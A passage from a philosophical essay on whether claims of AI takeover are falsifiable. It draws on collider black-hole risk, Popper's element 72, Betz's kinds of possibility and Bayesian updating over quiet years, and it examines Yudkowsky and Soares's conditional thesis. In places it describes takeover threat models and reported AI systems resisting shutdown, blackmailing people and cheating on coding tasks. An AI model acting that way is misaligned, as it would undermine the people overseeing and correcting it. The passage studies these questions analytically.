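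### What if the argument is wrong?

Rejecting H therefore depends on L, and on the physicists having made no mistake in using it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability people need is

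P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure, even though the argument is very probably sound.

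One in a thousand is a modest estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of the medical literature in which between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also describe a flaw in the safety case for an earlier collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States. Its defenders had argued that cosmic rays would already have destroyed the Earth or the Moon if such collisions were dangerous. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that people will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous the universe is, because nobody is left to observe the destroyed ones. By then the collider had been running for five years. After correcting the argument, they still put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

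The white dwarfs are better evidence in this respect. In the scenarios they exclude, black holes produced by cosmic rays pass through the Earth without harming it, so people would still be around to notice that old white dwarfs were missing.

Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for supplying several arguments, since it is less likely that all of them are flawed than that one is, but they still considered the question open. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, and the chance of a flawed argument was one in 10,000, then the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They knew of no argument that it was that low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) similarly criticizes a talk in which Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, because the chance that such a number is wrong is far greater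 than the number itself.

Ord and colleagues argue that the possibility of a flaw in any argument is no reason to fear dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a way in which dropping a pencil could end the world, so it is just as likely that *not* dropping it would, and the two dangers cancel out. The same reasoning applies to reading Latin poetry aloud. Their warning that any argument may be flawed is a good reason to distrust a figure like 10⁻⁴⁰, but someone who accepts it can still believe that the collider is harmless.

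The exclusion also covers only the collider that the physicists analysed. When others proposed a 100 TeV collider, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) had to work through the production, capture and growth of black holes again in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*.

### Element 72

An existence claim may also belong to a theory that is testable in other ways. Popper's example was element 72. A gap in the periodic table gave chemists reason to think the element existed, but according to Popper, all attempts to find it failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom.

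Imperial College London's *Hafnium and Niels Bohr* describes a long debate over whether the element now called hafnium belonged with the rare earths, a group of very similar metals, or below zirconium in the next column of the table. Bohr's theory placed it below zirconium. Aaserud's *1 January 1922* recounts that experimenters in France and England claimed to have found the element among the rare earths, and that Bohr was at first inclined to believe them. George Hevesy and Dirk Coster then investigated at Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. By the end of 1922 they had established that the element met the criteria set by his theory, and it was named after the Latin for Copenhagen.

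If the French and English experimenters had been right, their discovery would have both verified that element 72 exists and contradicted Bohr's theory. The bare claim "element 72 exists" was compatible with either result. Bohr's version could be contradicted because it also described the element. Popper explains in a footnote that adding an existential statement to a theory can make the whole theory easier to test.

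His history is slightly oversimplified. *Element 72—Hafnium* notes that Mendeleev, who devised the most influential early periodic table, had already put an undiscovered element with an atomic weight of about 180 (the modern value is 178.5) in zirconium's group. So chemists had more than a bare existence claim before Bohr. But Bohr gave a reason to exclude this element from the rare earths. Mendeleev had no good basis for doing so because he did not know how many rare earths there were.

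When a theory fails its tests, an existence claim that depended on it loses its support. This failure doesn't show that the claim is false, whereas a law that ruled it out would. The claim is then in the same position as the devil verse before anyone considers physics, in that nobody can refute it but there is no other reason to accept it.

### Claims as answers to problems

Some irrefutable claims belong to no testable theory and conflict with no known law. Popper thought people could still discuss such a claim rationally if they knew what problem it was meant to solve. Without knowing the problem, they could only take the claim or leave it, and would have nothing to discuss. He added that this would be true even of Newton's equations if someone presented them without mentioning the problems about falling bodies and planets they were meant to solve. Critics who know the problem can ask whether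 the claim solves it, whether it does so better or more simply than its rivals, and whether it only moves the difficulty somewhere else.

Popper's best example is itself an existential statement. Kant held that there exists a true description of a person's present state which, together with the laws of nature, would be enough to predict everything that person will do. No failed prediction can refute this, because the description may have been incomplete. But Kant believed it because he thought it followed from Newton's physics. Popper was confident that Kant would have given it up if someone had proved to him that it did not follow, although logic would not have compelled him to.

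Popper also imagined a critic who tells Kant to say exactly what the description would contain, so that others can test it. Popper rejected this demand, which assumes that nobody can discuss an irrefutable claim until someone replaces it with a testable one.

### Does anything rule out a disempowering AI?

Physicists had a detailed argument, based on tested laws, for ignoring the possibility that a collider would create a disastrous black hole. Nobody has produced an argument of that kind about AI takeover, though sceptics sometimes group the two together as disasters that sensible people can ignore.

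Rejecting the claim that an AI could disempower humanity would take a well-tested law that excludes it, and it is hard to find one. Humans exist, so the laws of physics allow matter to form something as intelligent as a human. No known law makes the human brain the upper limit, and evolution is very unlikely to have reached the limit with an organ that has to fit inside a skull and run on food. Conquerors have often taken control of other groups, so no law of nature prevents that either. "Humans can always switch off a machine" would exclude a disempowering AI if it were a well-tested law, but people have tested it mainly on machines much less capable than themselves, and the dispute is about more capable ones. "Every technology so far has left humans in charge" describes a finite list of cases, like Popper's statement about the height of everyone now living, so it is not a law either.

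The collider argument also relied on similar collisions having already occurred countless times in nature. There is no such record for AI. The equivalent of the old white dwarfs would be an ancient civilisation that had built advanced AI and kept control of it, and astronomers have not found one. The lack of a law ruling out the disempowerment of humanity by AI does not show that it could happen, but it leaves the claim open, unlike the black hole claim.

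*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points to another difference: the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. When an argument puts a risk at 10%, using the formula for flawed arguments to allow for a small chance of error hardly alters the result. The chance of error matters for extreme estimates, and Ord and colleagues note that it matters equally at both ends. Roman Yampolskiy, for example, puts the probability of catastrophe at 99.99%. If there is a 5% chance that his reasoning is flawed, and the probability of catastrophe would then be 50%, the overall figure falls to about 97.5%, and the chance of escape is about 250 times what he allowed. A sceptic who puts the risk at one in a billion needs to correct upwards.

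The claim that AI could disempower humanity is as isolated as the devil verse if the person making it gives no reason, but most people who worry about AI do give reasons. A common argument is that developers cannot reliably control which goals an AI system acquires, and that a capable system with almost any goal will do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. If this argument is right, some existing systems should resist being switched off when that would interrupt a task, and researchers can check whether they do.

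In this respect the AI claim is more like the claim about element 72 than like the devil verse. It is somewhat harder to test, though, because Bohr's theory made definite predictions about the element's chemistry, while theories of AI risk rarely specify how often a system should resist, or how capable it must be before it starts. Their supporters can therefore explain a reassuring test by saying that the system was too weak. And even if such a theory failed badly, AI might still be able to disempower humanity for some other reason, just as element 72 would still have existed if it had been a rare earth.

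Critics can also question the AI claim in the way Popper questioned Kant. The claim answers the question of what could happen if people built machines more capable than themselves. Rival answers are that such machines would remain tools, or that people would notice the dangerous ones in time. A critic can ask whether the claim only shifts the problem, as it would if its defenders explained an AI's bid for power by assuming that it wanted power. A critic can also ask whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade did roughly this when he said that the arguments don't hold water.

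Critics often insist that anyone who warns about AI must describe exactly how it would take over. This resembles the demand that Popper's imaginary critic made of Kant. A detailed scenario is useful because others can look for mistakes in it, and Michael Vermeer's team at RAND learned a good deal by constructing some. But people can still discuss the claim without one.

### Shown, not yet shown and excluded

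Climate scientists face a similar problem. The climate is so complicated that they cannot always attach reliable probabilities to outcomes, so they sometimes have to say only what is possible, including the worst case. The philosopher Gregor Betz (2009), in *Varieties of Possibility*, describes a dilemma between two policies for justifying such statements. Under "modal inductivism", scientists call an outcome possible only when they have positive grounds for thinking so, which means they may overlook real dangers. If they instead follow "modal falsificationism", they call an outcome possible until someone has ruled it out, and may have to take any number of far-fetched scenarios seriously.

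*What's the worst case?* (Betz 2010) argues for distinguishing several types of possibility, and *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (Betz 2016) defines them. Betz calls a possibility "verified" when scientists have shown that the outcome is consistent with their background knowledge, and "falsified" when they have shown that, given this knowledge, the outcome will not happen. Many outcomes that people can describe are neither. These words do not have Popper's meaning here, because scientists' background knowledge includes general laws as well as observations.

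The middle group is necessary because an outcome may conflict with what people know without anyone having noticed. For example, someone who has not tried dividing 1,517 by smaller numbers has neither shown that it is prime nor ruled it out. Scientists may also move an outcome to another group when they learn more or discover that something they took for knowledge was wrong.

| Claim | Standing | Grounds |
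|---|---|---|
| A Latin verse could summon the Devil | Excluded | Well-tested physics and biology |
| A machine could run and give out energy for ever without taking any in | Excluded | Conservation of energy |
| The LHC could make a black hole that consumes the Earth within the solar system's natural lifetime | Excluded | The arguments of Giddings and Mangano |
| The AI systems of early 2026 could disempower humanity | Excluded, if the 2026 International AI Safety Report was right | Its assessment of what those systems could do |
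| The laws of nature allow an AI to disempower humanity | Arguably shown | Human intelligence and human conquest are both physically possible |
| Humans could build such an AI by 2040 | Not yet shown | No known law rules it out, and nobody has shown how to do it |

Some of these placements are debatable. For example, someone who doubts that the example of human conquerors applies to machines would move the fifth claim into the middle group. But leaving a claim in the middle group does not mean it can be ignored. Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, lists neglecting relevant possibilities as a typical mistake in planning for an uncertain future.

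No observation by itself could refute any of the six claims, yet they fall into all three groups. Their shared form is therefore no reason to treat the AI claim like the devil verse, or to treat it differently. A sceptic who calls AI risk a modern devil verse has to identify something in physics, biology or computer science that rules it out. A believer can't support the claim by pointing out that nobody has refuted it, because nobody has refuted the devil verse either.

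## Time limits and gradual evidence

While human history continues, nobody can refute the prediction that some AI will disempower humanity, because the event may still be to come. A deadline changes this. If D(x, y) stands for "x disempowers humanity in year y", the open-ended prediction and the dated one are:

∃x∃y(Ax ∧ D(x, y))

∃x∃y(Ax ∧ D(x, y) ∧ y ≤ 2040)

Adding "by the end of 2040" to the prediction "an AI will disempower humanity" turns it into a bounded existential statement. Observing that humans still run their own affairs on 1 January 2041 would contradict this prediction and verify its denial, "no AI will disempower humanity by the end of 2040". Nobody can verify that no AI will ever disempower humanity, because that claim has no deadline.

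A prediction of human extinction with a deadline is falsifiable but not verifiable for human observers, which is the reverse of an ordinary existence claim. If someone predicts that an AI will kill everyone by the end of 2040, humans could see the prediction fail but could never see it come true.

### Passwords and cures

The same problem arises in computer security. Herley (2016) states in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that any claim that an event will occur can be verified but not falsified, unless someone specifies a time interval. One example is the claim that somebody will guess a six-character password for a bank account. However long the account stays safe, the guess may still be to come. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That would refute a claim that someone would guess it within ten years, but not the same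 claim without a time limit.

Watkins gives the example of a man who looks for a cure for a disease and keeps failing. If his hypothesis was that about three years of hard research would produce a cure, three years of failure refute it, and he can sensibly stop. If he never loses hope, the existence of a cure has become an article of faith for him, which Watkins compares to certain Christians' belief in a Second Coming. Watkins adds that such stubbornness sometimes does more for science than giving up. The man might find his cure in the fourth year, since a missed deadline refutes only the version of the claim that included it.

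However, adding a deadline does not make a "could" claim refutable. Herley discusses the equivalent in security, where a system is called insecure if a bad outcome *can* happen, whether or not it will. He argues that such a claim can't be refuted, because nobody can observe that something cannot happen. For example, "Someone could guess this password by the end of 2040" is not refuted if nobody has guessed it by then, since perhaps nobody tried.

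Some security experts assume that attackers will do whatever they can. A textbook that Herley quotes, for example, says that attackers "can (and will)" use any means available. The corresponding assumption about AI is that any system able to disempower humanity will promptly do so. Someone who accepts this must give up the claim that an AI could disempower humanity by 2035 if 2040 ends without a takeover. But the assumption is doubtful, because an AI with the ability might have no reason to use it, or might wait.

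### What an unsuccessful search shows

Watkins used his mermaid example to ask what a searcher should expect to observe if the mermaid exists. The reverse question is what the searcher should believe after finding nothing.

Suppose a sailor thinks there is a 50% chance that a mermaid lives in a certain bay. Out of a hundred such bays, fifty would have a mermaid, and searching a random tenth of each bay would find five of them on average. That would leave 95 bays where he had seen nothing, 45 of them with a mermaid, so after searching a tenth of one bay without finding her, he should lower his estimate from 50% to about 47%. If he still hasn't found her, his estimate should be 33% after he has searched half the bay and zero after he has searched all of it. If he thinks instead that she is equally likely to be anywhere in an endless ocean, no search he can complete should change his estimate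 that she exists.

The sailor's failure to find her in a tenth of the bay is some evidence that she doesn't exist, even though it contradicts nothing he believed. The more likely he was to find her there if she existed, the stronger the evidence. Years are like parts of the bay, except that people have to search them in order. A year without a takeover counts against the prediction only to the extent that its supporters thought a takeover might happen that year.

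### The argument about the Second Coming

In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published its communications strategy, which aims to persuade governments to shut down development of the most advanced AI. In the comments, the researcher Matthew Barnett complained that people at MIRI rarely make novel predictions about what will happen *before* an AI catastrophe, which makes their theories appear unfalsifiable.

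Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who describes his views as a less extreme version of MIRI's, replied that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. He argued that "X is unfalsifiable" is shorthand for "X and Y make the same predictions", so Y is equally unfalsifiable. He thought that theories of catastrophe and their rivals do make the same predictions until it is basically too late. He considered this unfortunate for humanity, but no reason to prefer the rivals.

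Martin Randall, another commenter, disagreed. He compared the theory that Jesus will come again with the theory that he will not. If Jesus comes tomorrow, that confirms the first theory and falsifies the second. If he doesn't, neither theory is falsified. So over any finite period, the first theory is unfalsifiable and the second is falsifiable.

Kokotajlo answered that someone who expects a Second Coming presumably gives it some chance of happening tomorrow, while someone who doesn't expect one gives it almost none. An uneventful tomorrow is therefore slight evidence against the theory, and enough uneventful days would falsify it, "or close enough". Its probability might never reach zero, but he pointed out that the same is true of respectable theories in cosmology. They allow a tiny chance that a brain with any given set of experiences will form at random in empty space, so strictly speaking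 no experience contradicts them. Randall replied that cosmologists assume they are not such brains.

Randall thought the two were using different definitions of the word, and that Barnett had used it in its usual sense, which is also Popper's. Randall preferred to call two theories indistinguishable when they make exactly the same predictions. Kokotajlo conceded that this was a very good point.

Randall is right that, in this sense, the prediction of a takeover and its denial are not *equally* unfalsifiable. But Kokotajlo is right that evidence can count against a theory without contradicting it, which matters more to someone deciding what to believe. His argument needs an extra premise about when the believer expects the event, because the sentence "Jesus will come again" gives no probability for tomorrow and the believer has to supply one. Someone who is sure that Jesus won't return for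 a thousand years learns nothing when he doesn't return tomorrow.

### How much does a quiet period show?

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI will ever take over and disempower humanity, and a 10% chance that this will happen by the end of 2040. Out of a hundred equally likely futures, twenty contain a takeover, and in ten of those it happens by the deadline. If 2040 ends without a takeover, the forecaster can rule out those ten. Ninety futures remain, and ten of them contain a later takeover, so the probability should fall from 20% to about 11%.

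Now suppose that only 5% of the takeover probability lies before the end of 2040, which is one of the twenty takeover futures. If no takeover happens by then, 99 futures remain, 19 of them with a takeover, and the probability falls only to about 19%. The two forecasters began with the same 20% and saw the same events, but they had spread that probability differently over time.

In general, if *p* is the probability that a takeover ever happens, and *f* is the fraction of that probability that lies before the deadline, the probability after a quiet period is

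*p*(1 − *f*) / (1 − *pf*).

| Starting probability | After a quiet period, if *f* = 5% | If *f* = 50% | If *f* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | 11% | 2% |
| 80% | 79% | 67% | 29% |
| 99% | 98.9% | 98% | 91% |

A quiet period multiplies the odds of a takeover by 1 − *f*, whatever they were before. With *f* at 50%, odds of 1 to 4 (20%) become 1 to 8 (11%), and odds of 4 to 1 (80%) become 2 to 1 (67%). Randall's one-way logic therefore still holds when people think in probabilities, because quiet periods can only gradually lower the odds, while a single takeover would prove the prediction at once.

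Each day that passes without the predicted event lowers the probability very little. If the first forecaster spreads the ten points evenly over the years from 2027 to 2040, one such day lowers the 20% by less than two thousandths of a percentage point.

A commenter on MIRI's post, evidently Barnett, put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at 10–20%, but the chance in the next five years at only about 1%. Five years without extinction should therefore lower his estimate for the century to roughly 9–19%. He had criticised MIRI for making few predictions that could be checked before a catastrophe, but the next five years will hardly test his own estimate either. That isn't a flaw in the estimate if he is right about when the danger will come.

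The formula also applies to "could" claims if people say how likely an AI with the ability would be to use it. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that AI systems will be able to disempower humanity at some time before the end of 2040, and a 20% chance that, if able, they will have done so by then. If 2040 ends and AI has not disempowered humanity, the 50% falls only to about 44%. With 90% in place of the 20%, it would fall to about 9%. Years without disempowerment can therefore be evidence against a "could" claim, though they cannot refute it.

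### Quiet years before a disaster

Gradual evidence can also lead people away from the truth. *Predictable updating about AI risk* uses the example of travelling down a river that may end in a waterfall. One reader of the essay pointed out that a traveller becomes less worried with every mile that passes without a waterfall, and if there is one at the end, all those changes were in the wrong direction.

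Someone might give AI catastrophe a 1% chance in each year from 2027 through 2050, and no chance after that, for a total of 24%. After twelve quiet years, the remaining chance should be about 14%, and after a quiet 2049 it should be 1.3%. But the risk for the coming year has risen slightly, from 1% to 1.3%, because 23 of the original 100 equally likely futures have been ruled out, and one of the remaining 77 has a catastrophe in 2050. On this forecast, a long quiet record would be a reason to worry less about the future as a whole, but not a reason to take fewer precautions in the last year.

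A forecaster who expects to become less worried shouldn't lower his estimate now, because he also has a small chance of becoming much more worried. If he starts at 20% and places half of that probability before 2041, then in 90 of 100 possible futures there is no catastrophe by 2041 and his estimate falls to about 11%. In the other ten the catastrophe happens and his estimate rises to 100%, so the average across all 100 is still 20%.

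Predictions of extinction also face a difficulty, which Tegmark and Bostrom raised about colliders, in that nobody would be left to observe the bad outcome. But someone who survives fifty rounds of Russian roulette has good reason to suspect that the gun was empty, even though he could not have observed the outcome in which he died. People who made a forecast in 2026 and are alive to check it in 2041 seem to be in the same position. The difficulty does not arise if a takeover would leave survivors.

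### Moving the date

Evidence can count against a forecast even if it doesn't name a single year. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra drafted a report on when it would become affordable to train AI that transforms the world. According to Randall, her projection, which assumed that nobody paused AI development, ran from 2025 to 2100, with 2040 as the most likely year and 2050 as the median. He objects to people who treat 2050 as a schedule. If 2050 passed without such an AI, the forecast would not be refuted, but the years that held half of its probability would be over.

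Other forecasters decline to give dates. Randall quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who calls naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". Yudkowsky worries that any numbers he gave would be worse than the intuitions behind them. He may well be describing honestly what he knows, and a made-up date would be no improvement. But if a forecaster doesn't give even a range of dates, nobody else can work out *f* and therefore how much a quiet decade should count against the forecast.

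Barnett reported another of Yudkowsky's defences, that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps leading to them. One commenter supported it with the example of a radioactive atom whose half-life is one minute. Nobody can predict when the atom will decay, but it will almost certainly do so within an hour. The example shows that a forecaster can know the outcome without knowing the path, but the half-life also gives the prediction a timescale. The chance of such an atom lasting an hour is about one in a billion billion, so if it did, physicists would conclude that they were wrong about the half-life. A prediction that the atom will decay eventually could not be tested this way, because it sets no time limit.

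As the early years of a forecast pass without an AI takeover, an honest forecaster's predicted date will usually move later, so a later date is not in itself a sign of evasion. But the total probability the forecaster gives to a takeover should fall as well. Suppose a forecaster gives a takeover a 1% chance in each of the twenty years from 2027 to 2046, and none after that. At first the total is 20%, and if a takeover happens at all, it is as likely to come by the end of 2036 as later. After ten years without a takeover, that halfway date has moved to the end of 2041, and the total has fallen to 11%.

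A forecaster can avoid counting years without a takeover as evidence against the forecast by moving the date back and keeping the total probability the same. Suppose they give a 20% chance of takeover, with half of that probability before 2041, and plan to give 20% again in 2041 if nothing has happened. Today's figure should then have been 28%, which is the 10% chance of a takeover before 2041 plus 20% of the remaining 90%.

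If no AI has taken over by 2041, but AI systems have turned out far more capable and harder to control than the forecaster expected, the total probability of a takeover might reasonably stay at 20% or rise. The forecaster should then be able to say what new evidence justifies that figure, and should admit that the years without a takeover were a reason to lower it.

Someone who announces every January that a takeover will come "within ten years" makes a falsifiable prediction each time. If no takeover has come by the end of 2036, the prediction made in January 2027 has failed, but by then the speaker has made nine more. The problem is how the speaker treats the failures, and the obvious remedy is to keep a record of every prediction and count how many have failed.

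A whole movement is harder to test by its deadlines. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) renewed the charge of unfalsifiability and complained that the AI safety community has no standard argument and no single text for critics to answer. The community also has no single set of dates. When one forecaster's deadline passes, the others can fairly say that it was never theirs, since people are answerable only for their own forecasts. Critics therefore have to test one forecaster at a time.

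### Popper's infinite universe

Kokotajlo said that enough uneventful days would leave a prediction all but falsified. This holds for anyone who starts below 100% and spreads the probability over definite dates, although the dates may be so remote that no living person will see it fall much. It doesn't hold for someone who starts at 100%, because the formula then gives 100% whatever *f* is, as long as some of the probability still lies ahead. Popper argued that in a large enough universe, every unbounded existential statement starts at 100%, including the one about the devil-summoning verse. A simple version of the argument follows.

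1. Suppose the universe contains infinitely many places, and each has a one in a million chance of containing a thing of the kind in question, whatever the other places contain.
2. The chance that a million places contain no such thing is about 37%. For ten million places it is about 0.005%, and as the number grows it shrinks towards zero. In an infinite universe, the probability that at least one such thing exists is therefore 1.
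3. Searchers can examine only a finite number of places. If they find nothing, infinitely many places remain, and the probability is still 1.

Popper called such statements "almost logically true", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Only evidence with a probability of zero could lower their probability, and ordinary observation reports have probabilities above zero. Popper was arguing against the view that scientists should accept hypotheses according to their probability, since anyone who held that view would apparently have to be certain that the verse exists.

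This is consistent with Watkins's conclusion about mermaids. If mermaids have a small chance of existing in each of infinitely many places, one almost certainly exists somewhere, but someone searching by boat still has almost no chance of finding one.

The weak point is the first step, which assumes that each place has its own independent chance of containing a mermaid. A law of nature that ruled out mermaids would rule them out everywhere. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance each to such a law and to the one-in-a-million hypothesis. If a search of a million places finds nothing, the probability that mermaids exist falls from 50% to about 27%. So finite evidence can lower the probability of an unbounded existential statement, if the person gives some probability to a law against it. Popper would not have accepted this reply, because he held that every universal law has a probability of zero.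 But that view is controversial, and someone who thinks a law such as the conservation of energy has a good chance of being true need not be certain that a perpetual motion machine exists somewhere.

Even if Popper's argument works, it supports at most the claim that somewhere in an infinite universe, some AI disempowers the species that built it. It does not show that an AI will disempower humanity, because that claim concerns one species on one planet. Nor can it establish that the laws of nature allow such an AI, because it assumes that each place has some chance of containing one.

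The argument might still work with time in place of space. If the risk of a takeover were 1% every year forever, the chance of one would reach about 63% within a century and over 99% within five centuries, so a takeover at some point would be practically certain. But the yearly risk may change. If it began at 1% and halved every year as people learned to control AI, the total risk would be only about 2%, however long humanity lasted. Human history may also end for some other reason. And hardly anyone is certain that there is a constant risk at all. Someone who gave a 20% chance to a permanent risk of 1% a year, and an 80% chance to no risk, should lower the 20% to about 8% after a century without a takeover.

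## Conditional claims: "if anyone builds it without solving alignment, everyone dies"

Someone who predicts an AI takeover has to guess whether people will ever build a machine capable of one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares avoid that guess in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which states only what follows if somebody does. They make the claim more fully in *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the book's website, where they write that if any group anywhere builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", with "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI", then everyone on Earth will die. They add that they do not mean this as hyperbole.

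This is a conditional claim, and it is also a universal statement, because it covers every AI of a certain kind. Let U(x, y) mean that someone completes x, a superintelligence of that kind, in year y. Let D(x, z) now mean that x kills everyone in year z. If the deaths must follow within n years, the thesis becomes:

∀x∀y(U(x, y) → ∃z(D(x, z) ∧ y ≤ z ≤ y + n))

In words, any AI of this kind kills everyone within n years of its completion. Yudkowsky and Soares's sentence gives no value for n. A version with no time limit is harder to test, so suppose n is 10.

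### What would refute the thesis

The formula contains both an "all" and a "some", like "every substance has a solvent". Hempel warned that such statements are usually neither verifiable nor falsifiable. Nobody can show that a substance has no solvent, for example, by trying every possible one. But the formula's time limit leaves only eleven calendar years in which the deaths could occur, so people can check every year.

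1. Suppose that the thesis is true and n is 10.
2. A laboratory completes *a*, a superintelligence of the relevant kind, in 2030: U(*a*, 2030).
3. It follows that *a* kills everyone in some year from 2030 to 2040.
4. On 1 January 2041 people are still alive, which contradicts step 3.

The thesis is therefore falsifiable. People living under the rule of *a* would also refute it, since it predicts their deaths. If D meant disempowerment instead, refuting it would require humans to still be in control in 2041.

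Anyone could check that people were alive, but it would be harder to show that *a* was an AI of the kind the thesis describes, and a determined defender would probably dispute that part of the report.

### While nobody has built one

In the logic used so far, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so "if anyone builds it without solving alignment, everyone dies" is true by default. So is "if anyone builds it, everyone lives to be 200". If governments adopted the worldwide ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want, and it held permanently, both claims would stay true.

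A material conditional (→) is true whenever its "if" part is false, but people don't use warnings that way. A label on a bottle of tap water that reads "if you drink this, you will die" is wrong even if nobody drinks the water. Yudkowsky and Soares must likewise mean that if anyone *were* to build a superintelligence, everyone *would* die. Philosophers call this a counterfactual conditional and often write it with □→ in place of →.

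Ten years of survival alongside a superintelligence would refute both the plain version and the counterfactual. If nobody ever builds one, the plain version is true, but the counterfactual could be true or false. As with "could" claims, a complete record of history would not settle which.

A counterfactual is about circumstances much like the actual ones. "If you dropped that glass on the stone floor, it would break" can be true even though it's physically possible for a cushion to be lying there. So a critic can't refute the thesis by describing a lucky accident in which current techniques produce a friendly superintelligence. The critic has to argue that something like this would happen. Supporters can't rely on possibility alone either. Barnett and colleagues point out that one of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI named Sable, and a coherent story of disaster doesn't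 show that disaster would follow.

### Deciding afterwards what counted

Suppose that 2041 arrives, people are alive, and a defender of the thesis replies that somebody must have solved alignment after all. Leaving out the dates, let S stand for "is a superintelligence" and L for "is aligned". The thesis that an unaligned superintelligence kills everyone is:

∀x((Sx ∧ ¬Lx) → Dx)

If the only evidence that the defender accepts for alignment is that people survived, then "not aligned" has come to mean "kills everyone", and the thesis turns into:

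∀x((Sx ∧ Dx) → Dx)

The thesis then amounts to "any superintelligence that kills everyone kills everyone", which is true by definition and gives nobody a reason to worry. A defender who replies that *a* can't have been a superintelligence, since it failed to kill everyone, also makes the thesis true by definition. Both replies resemble defending "all swans are white" by denying that a black swan is a swan.

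The remedy is to define the "if" part in advance, in terms that people can check without knowing who survived. "Using anything remotely like current techniques" does this better than "without solving alignment". Today's developers train large neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a network's internal numbers to improve its performance, and they do not understand the resulting networks in detail. An inspector could tell from a laboratory's records whether it had built *a* this way.

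"Superintelligence" needs the same treatment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines it by ability, as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Testers could set an AI such tasks and score the answers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a different threshold in his essay *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the first point at which AIs would have a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they tried. This threshold also leaves open whether they will try, so it does not make the thesis true by definition. But nobody could directly observe that an AI had this ability unless the AI used it.

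Both sides still have room for evasion. After a decade of survival, a defender could argue that the methods of 2030 were not remotely like those of 2025. "All cognitive tasks" is also a strict standard, since an AI that surpassed humans at every task but one would not meet it. Critics could cheat too, by calling a mediocre chatbot a superintelligence and citing human survival as a refutation. To meet Popper's demand that people specify in advance what would refute their theory, Yudkowsky and Soares could list the changes in technique that would take an AI outside their claim, and both sides could agree on the tests an AI would have to pass to count as a superintelligence.

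### The cost of a direct test

Testing the thesis directly would require building a superintelligence and waiting ten years. People could learn the result only if the thesis were false, because if it were true everyone would be dead. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, advise against testing the hypothesis that AI might cause human extinction unless we are already confident that it is false. Gathering indirect evidence is safer, but they note that it also typically requires building powerful AI, which adds to any risk there is.

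Some claims that are equally dangerous to test have excellent support. We can know that the warning on a bottle of cyanide is correct without drinking from it. Chemists can identify the contents, and doctors know how cyanide stops cells from using oxygen and what smaller doses do to people. The warning is credible because it follows from theories with many other consequences that people have checked. Anyone who believes the thesis about superintelligence needs a similar theory, with consequences that can be checked on weaker AI systems as the effects of cyanide can be checked at smaller doses.

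The theory may support only "very probably", not "always". In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI's preferences would be aligned with ours, which is slightly weaker than "impossible". A single case of survival would then be strong evidence against the thesis but would not contradict it. For example, if everyone's death has a probability of 95% under the thesis and 5% under its rival, survival should lower someone's confidence in the thesis from 50% to 5%.

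### "Functionally unfalsifiable"

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, think that Yudkowsky and Soares have no such theory. Barnett and colleagues read the book as predicting that AIs trained by methods like today's will have alien preferences and, once more powerful than humans, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They concede that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual unfriendly superintelligence as evidence, but argue that a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligences is "functionally unfalsifiable".

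The word "functionally" matters because the thesis is falsifiable in Popper's logical sense. Their complaint is that nobody could use the refutation, since it would come only after humanity had taken the risk. This is a reasonable objection to a theory that can be refuted only that late, but whether Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is one depends on what it implies about weaker systems.

Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of evasion. Chatbots are mostly friendly, but the book's online supplement dismisses this as weak evidence because developers kept training them until they talked that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that anyone's behaviour can be explained away like this. If a co-worker brings home-made cookies to the office, the motive could be generosity or a plot to poison everyone, but a plot is implausible without specific evidence for it. They add that Yudkowsky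 and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make AI at today's level friendly, yet always maintain afterwards that their theory was compatible with the evidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right about friendly talk to the extent that their theory and its rivals predict it equally. If both theories give a 95% chance that a chatbot trained to sound friendly will sound friendly, hearing it do so should change nobody's mind. But they can't treat every reassuring result this way. The same supplement cites cases of AIs blackmailing people and cheating on coding tasks as what their theory predicts. Suppose that the theory gives a 90% chance that a certain test will uncover bad behaviour, and a rival gives 60%. Bad behaviour then multiplies the odds of the theory by 1.5, and a clean result divides them by 4. Anyone who would have counted the first result in favour must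 count the second against, and in this example it counts for more. (Whether the misbehaviour seen so far does support the theory is a separate question.)

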